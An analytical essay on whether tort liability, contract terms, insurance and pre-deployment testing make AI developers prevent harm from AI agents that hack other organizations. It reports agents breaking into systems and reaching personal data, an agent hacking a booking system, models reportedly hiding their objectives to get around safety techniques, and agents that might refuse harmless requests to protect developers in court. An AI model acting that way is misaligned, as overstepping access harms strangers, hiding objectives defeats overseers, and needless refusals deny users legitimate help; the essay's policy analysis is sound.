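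It has until about July 2028 to sue under the federal law and July 2029 under California's. It is also no longer the only potential plaintiff. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its AI agents entered their systems, and that some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

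## Whether the threat of liability makes developers take care beforehand

No company hacked by an AI agent appears to have sued the agent's developer yet. If developers expect that to continue, they have less reason to prevent future break-ins, however good the victims' legal claims are. Supporters of negligence law and of strict liability both count on developers taking precautions because they expect to pay for any harm they cause. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the threat of liability will be enough, which is one reason they want AI agents that refuse to break the law.

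### What a developer expects to pay

In the simplest economic model, a company compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it expects to avoid by taking it. In the earlier hacking test example, a $200,000 review of suspicious logs cut the chance of a $10 million break-in from 5% to 1%. Doing the review saves the developer an expected $500,000 in damages (5% of $10 million), because under negligence law it is liable only if it skipped the review. The review is therefore worth its $200,000 cost.

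This assumes that every victim finds out, sues and collects the full loss. In the table, each row adds an obstacle to those above it:

| Situation (invented figures) | Expected damages if the developer skips the review | Is the $200,000 review worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim sues and recovers its whole loss | $500,000 | Yes |
| Only half of victims find out who broke in | $250,000 | Yes |
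| Only 40% of those victims seek compensation | $100,000 | No |
| The law covers only a quarter of the loss | $25,000 | No |
| The developer has only $1 million to pay with | $10,000 | No |

The review would still save other companies $400,000 on average in every row, but the developer has less and less reason to pay for it.

Most of these obstacles have already appeared in 2026. Two of the organizations that Claude hacked had not noticed, Hugging Face did not want to sue, and the economic loss rule may exclude most of its costs. Small losses are even less likely to reach a court. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. Few people would hire a lawyer over a loss that small, even if AI agents did the same thing to thousands of people.

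Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the prospect of years in court can change a company's behavior even if it never loses a case. But a developer has to judge its own risks correctly before liability can guide it. The developers that most underestimate the danger may release the most models, because they expect to pay the least.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this limit counts against strict liability in some cases.

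Suppose a developer could spend $4 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution reduces the expected loss by $10 million, so it is worthwhile for society. But the developer has only $300 million. Under strict liability, it would lose everything after an accident whether or not it had been careful, so the precaution saves it an expected $3 million (1% of $300 million), which is less than the precaution costs. Under negligence law, taking the precaution frees it from liability altogether, which saves it an expected $6 million (2% of $300 million). The developer therefore buys the precaution under negligence law but not under strict liability. If it had less than $200 million, it would skip the precaution under both.

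The result depends on the court knowing which precaution to demand. Anat Lior, the law professor who compared AI agents to employees, doubts that courts can do this yet. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that Lior favors strict liability for now and expects a shift to negligence once the industry has discovered "the seat belts and the airbags of AI". That order is reasonable for developers that can pay damages, but strict liability would need compulsory insurance as well for those that can't.

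Even the richest developers could not pay the full damages for a large enough disaster. A developer with $100 billion has no more financial reason to prevent an accident that costs $1 trillion than one that costs $100 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think an enormous award would be unfair.

### Evidence from medicine, roads and consumer products

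Researchers have mostly tested whether liability reduces accidents by studying what happens when legislatures weaken it. Many American states have capped the damages that patients can receive for pain and suffering. If the threat of lawsuits makes hospitals careful, these caps should lead to more injuries.

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that hospital care became less safe after states capped malpractice damages. Their study, described in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman 2022), used hospital records from 31 states between 1999 and 2010. Five of those states introduced caps during that time, and Zabinski and Black compared the change in those five with the change in the others, using 22 measures of avoidable harm. Preventable injuries rose by about 16% after the caps, while malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31%.

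The effect is surprisingly large. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, as Nora Freeman Engstrom noted in a 2015 review of an earlier version of the study for the law journal Jotwell. Insurance pays most of the successful claims, and a careless doctor's premium seldom rises afterward. However, the study found no clear increase in deaths, and some other change in the five states might explain the effect.

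Other medical research mostly finds smaller effects or none. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of liability and quality of care, most of which found no statistically significant link. Needleman, who wants California to raise its cap, replies that many of the studies were too small to detect a link. He adds that in all but one of the studies of weakened liability, the estimates were consistent with worse care. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena used national hospital and health surveys covering about three decades and concluded that liability plays "at most a modest role" in improving care.

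In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on damages reduce the amount of treatment without generally making patients worse off. A hospital association, whose members benefit from caps, helped fund the review. But one study they discuss is hard to dismiss, in which Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber looked at US military hospitals when active-duty patients could not sue. Those patients received less testing, and spending on their hospital stays was about 5% lower, with no measurable harm to their health.

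Doctors seem to respond to liability, but partly by ordering tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. Developers could respond similarly. An AI agent that shows ten warnings and refuses harmless requests might help its developer in court without preventing any break-ins.

Evidence about driving is mixed too. Under no-fault insurance, injured people claim from their own insurer and have a more limited right to sue the driver who hit them. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied all fifty states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws increased road deaths by about 6%. Some researchers also found more deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which went further in abolishing lawsuits, but others found no effect in American states.

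For consumer products, more liability may even cause accidents. Limits on lawsuits in American states between 1981 and 2000 were associated with an estimated 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road deaths. One possible reason is that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper. Another is that people take more care when they can't sue. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok tested this in 2012 with small aircraft, whose makers are exempt from most claims once a plane is 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after that age, and owners and pilots seemed to take more care.

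A business that expected the developer to pay for any harm might give its AI agent more passwords than the job needs. This is a good reason to reduce the damages a careless customer can recover, but not those of a stranger who was hacked, because the stranger had no control over the AI agent.

None of these industries closely resembles AI. A large developer that pays its own damages should respond to them more than an insured doctor does. But a patient knows which hospital performed the operation, while someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI agent was involved.

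### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose the risks to investors. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its October 2026 filing to them, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) had already reported, from a copy of the prospectus, that customers and users might sue over what Anthropic's AI agents do.

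Anthropic also warned that the limits on liability in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company listed several unsettled legal questions, including whether an AI agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when those actions can legally bind the business that deployed the agent.

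These statements show that Anthropic's lawyers take liability seriously, but they are weak evidence that liability has made its models safer. Securities law may have influenced those 93 pages more than negligence law did. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of such a filing, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of.

### What changed after July

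Developers became more careful after the attack on Hugging Face, before anyone had sued over it. Anthropic began searching its test records for break-ins two days after OpenAI's admission. OpenAI installed a new monitoring system. It described its new precautions in August, a month before the first lawsuit, although fifteen attorneys general had already written to it.

The law of negligence was also the same in June, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert. If the threat of damages had been a strong influence, it should have led them to stop the test. The threat may have become stronger in July, because the attack made lawsuits seem more likely, but developers were also worried about regulators, customers and their reputations. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each of these concerns mattered. One attack also doesn't show that liability never makes developers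 take care, since nobody counts the attacks that careful testing has prevented.

An AI incident can damage the reputation of companies that would not be sued over it. Ortutay reports that Anthropic listed a serious incident involving any advanced AI system as a risk to its business, even if its own models were not responsible. That risk gives Anthropic much more reason to want its competitors to be careful than a negligence claim against OpenAI would.

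Lawsuits may have more effect on what companies write down. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies to document how they control risks, because jurors may treat an AI agent's unexpected conduct as a sign of poor safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that, to keep developers from avoiding such records, a legislature could require research into risks or let developers cite it as evidence of care.

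### Contracts that move the risk to customers

A developer can also use its terms of service to reduce what it expects to pay, without making its AI agents safer. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was more. Under terms like these, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if an AI agent had deleted work worth $50,000. Some courts would refuse to enforce such a limit, especially if the developer had been grossly negligent.

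Moving risk to the customer makes sense when the customer can control it. PocketOS, for example, could have kept its powerful key away from the coding agent. But no customer can retrain a model or see how its developer tested it.

These limits don't bind strangers, such as Hugging Face, but the economic loss rule often stops strangers from claiming purely financial losses at all. Customers can claim those losses under their contracts, but only up to the limit. As a result, developers pay for little of the purely financial harm that their AI agents cause through carelessness.

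### Care enforced by insurers

Insurance could restore some of the missing incentive, because the insurer charges before anything goes wrong. An insurer might charge $2 million a year to cover a developer's hacking tests, or $1.2 million if the developer isolates the tests from the internet and has someone monitor them. The developer would immediately save $800,000 a year by taking precautions that the threat of a distant lawsuit might never have persuaded it to take. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums could influence companies more reliably than the possibility of being sued. Hartford Steam Boiler has inspected the boilers it insures since the 1860s, also to encourage care before an accident.

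However, insurance weakens the incentive to take care if premiums don't depend on how careful the customer is, which is often the case for doctors. An insurer that can't tell a secure sandbox from a badly built one will charge the developers of both the same. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some scholars think insurers' ability to monitor their customers is often exaggerated.

Most insurers don't yet price AI separately. Douglas reports that more than 90% of their exposure to AI is in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude it. In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. A business with silent cover may be able to claim, but its premium gives it no reason to choose a safer AI agent.

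Silent cover also leads to arguments after a loss. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) raises the question of whether insurers will treat a break-in like the one at Hugging Face as an ordinary cyber event. Cyber insurance developed around criminals who steal data or demand a ransom, but no human intended this attack.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. Lior does not expect exclusions to spread as they did in cyber insurance, because businesses use AI for almost everything. Exclusions could still increase care at first, since a deployer without cover has to pay for its own mistakes, but they also leave more victims facing a defendant that can't pay.

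Others sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 a Canadian company, Armilla, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched the same year, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance alongside the audit. Combining insurance with an audit has more potential to prevent harm, because a developer has to fix problems to pass, but it works only if the insurer loses money when its standard is too easy.

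Insurers also need to predict what courts will do. Douglas cites a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI, in which judges mostly applied existing law instead of inventing new rules. That should make ordinary claims easier to price, but insurers can learn little from it about claims by strangers who were hacked, which courts have not yet decided.

### Disasters too large to insure

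Insurance works best when customers' losses happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. It expects to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $25 million. Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it costs each of them $1 million. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but if the flaw causes those losses, the insurer owes $1 billion. An insurer with $50 million could pay its customers only 5% of what it owes them.

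Real losses would fall somewhere between these two cases. But a very large number of AI agents run on a few models, so a single flaw could affect businesses that have nothing else in common. Nobody has enough experience to estimate how likely this is either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, and the warning is therefore plausible.

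Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor's operator must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law limits their liability to roughly that amount, so victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for the rest.

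A similar arrangement for AI would pay victims even if the responsible developer went bankrupt, and would give every developer a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. But a developer would pay only part of the cost of its own accident, which would weaken its reason to prevent one. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) discusses a broader option, a fund that would compensate victims of AI agents quickly without deciding who was at fault. Such a fund could help people whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit, but it would encourage care only if riskier developers had to pay more into it.

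### Checking AI agents before deployment

A duty to build law-following AI agents, enforced by tests before deployment, avoids several of these limits. It doesn't depend on a victim noticing a break-in or proving a recoverable loss. It also works on a company that can't afford to pay damages, because a regulator can refuse to let the company deploy its agent.

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation is better when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Liability is better when companies know much more about their risks than a regulator does. It is also often cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Both reasons for regulation apply to AI agents that could cause a disaster or hack strangers unnoticed. But developers also know far more about their models than any regulator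 does, so the case for required testing depends on how good the tests are.

Suppose a regulator tests 100 AI agents at $100,000 each. The test stops 80% of the dangerous agents, but also 10% of the safe ones. Each dangerous agent would cause $5 million of harm, and each safe agent stopped costs society $2 million in delay.

| Average result (invented figures) | If 10 of the 100 are dangerous | If 2 of the 100 are dangerous |
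|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $40 million | $8 million |
| Cost of wrongly stopping safe AI agents | $18 million | $19.6 million |
| Cost of testing | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net result | $12 million gain | $21.6 million loss |

If each dangerous agent would instead cause $50 million of harm, testing would be worthwhile even if there were only two of them. This supports starting with AI agents that do high-stakes work, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, and leaving agents that book restaurants to ordinary liability.

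The test may also become less accurate as models improve. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company expects it may become less able to measure their alignment. If the developer can't tell whether its model is safe, a regulator using the same methods probably can't either. Liability has an advantage because a court examines what the AI agent did rather than what a test predicted.

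Developers will probably ask for protection from lawsuits in return for passing such tests. Haykel calls this the "carrot", where the law gives immunity to developers that accept outside audits and publish more about their systems. This immunity could encourage developers to be more open about problems, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even conditional immunity reduces the incentive to do more than the rules require. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw a month after its AI agent passed would have less reason to fix it, unless the immunity ended when the developer learned of the flaw.
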